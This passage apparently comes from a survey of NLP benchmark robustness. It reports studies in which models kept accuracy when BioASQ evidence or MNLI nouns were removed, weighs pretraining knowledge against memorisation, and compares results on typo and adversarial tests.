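A model can also keep its accuracy because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which each question comes with passages of evidence. They damaged the passages but left the questions unchanged.

Models tend to answer "yes" when the evidence is damaged, so the researchers used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. With no evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On MNLI without premises, they kept 26% to 51%. On recent BioASQ tests, a classifier trained only on the questions did no better than always answering "yes", so cues in the questions' wording don't explain the result.

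Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the retained accuracy either. The researchers compared how much accuracy models kept on older and newer questions, including some written after the models' training data was collected, and the results overlapped. They used factoid questions because each year has too few yes/no ones. The most likely explanation is biomedical knowledge from pretraining. A model may have learned that a drug treats a disease from the same paper that the evidence quotes. That is exposure to the source, but it lets the model answer correctly however the question is worded.

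### What carries over to typos and synonyms

BERT-base kept most of its accuracy on MNLI without nouns, but TextFooler's adversarial search pushed a similar BERT model's accuracy far below chance on the same benchmark. The cues that remain without nouns therefore offer little protection against such a search, which finds the words the answer depends on, whether the model uses them as a shortcut or understands them.

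Typos at random positions are a different case, because they usually leave both the meaning and the cues intact. A model could use either to keep its answer, so a small drop on MNLI would not show which it used. Nie and colleagues report results on a version of MNLI with spelling errors. RoBERTa scored 86.3% on this version and 91.0% on ordinary MNLI, while BERT scored 78.3% and 86.0%. InferSent, an older recurrent model, scored 58.3% with the errors. The models rank in the usual order, but the items are public and in MNLI's style, so the test does not rule out shortcuts or exposure. Romanou and colleagues' tests have the same limitation, because they applied typos and paraphrases to well-known benchmarks. In those tests, a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

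Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the new inference items only with damage that destroys meaning. They used no adversarial attacks and tested no recurrent models, so their results don't explain why BERT usually resists synonym swaps better than an LSTM. Their finding that exposure made no difference may not extend to small edits. A model may no longer recognise a stored item once every noun is gone, but a single typo leaves almost all of the original wording intact.
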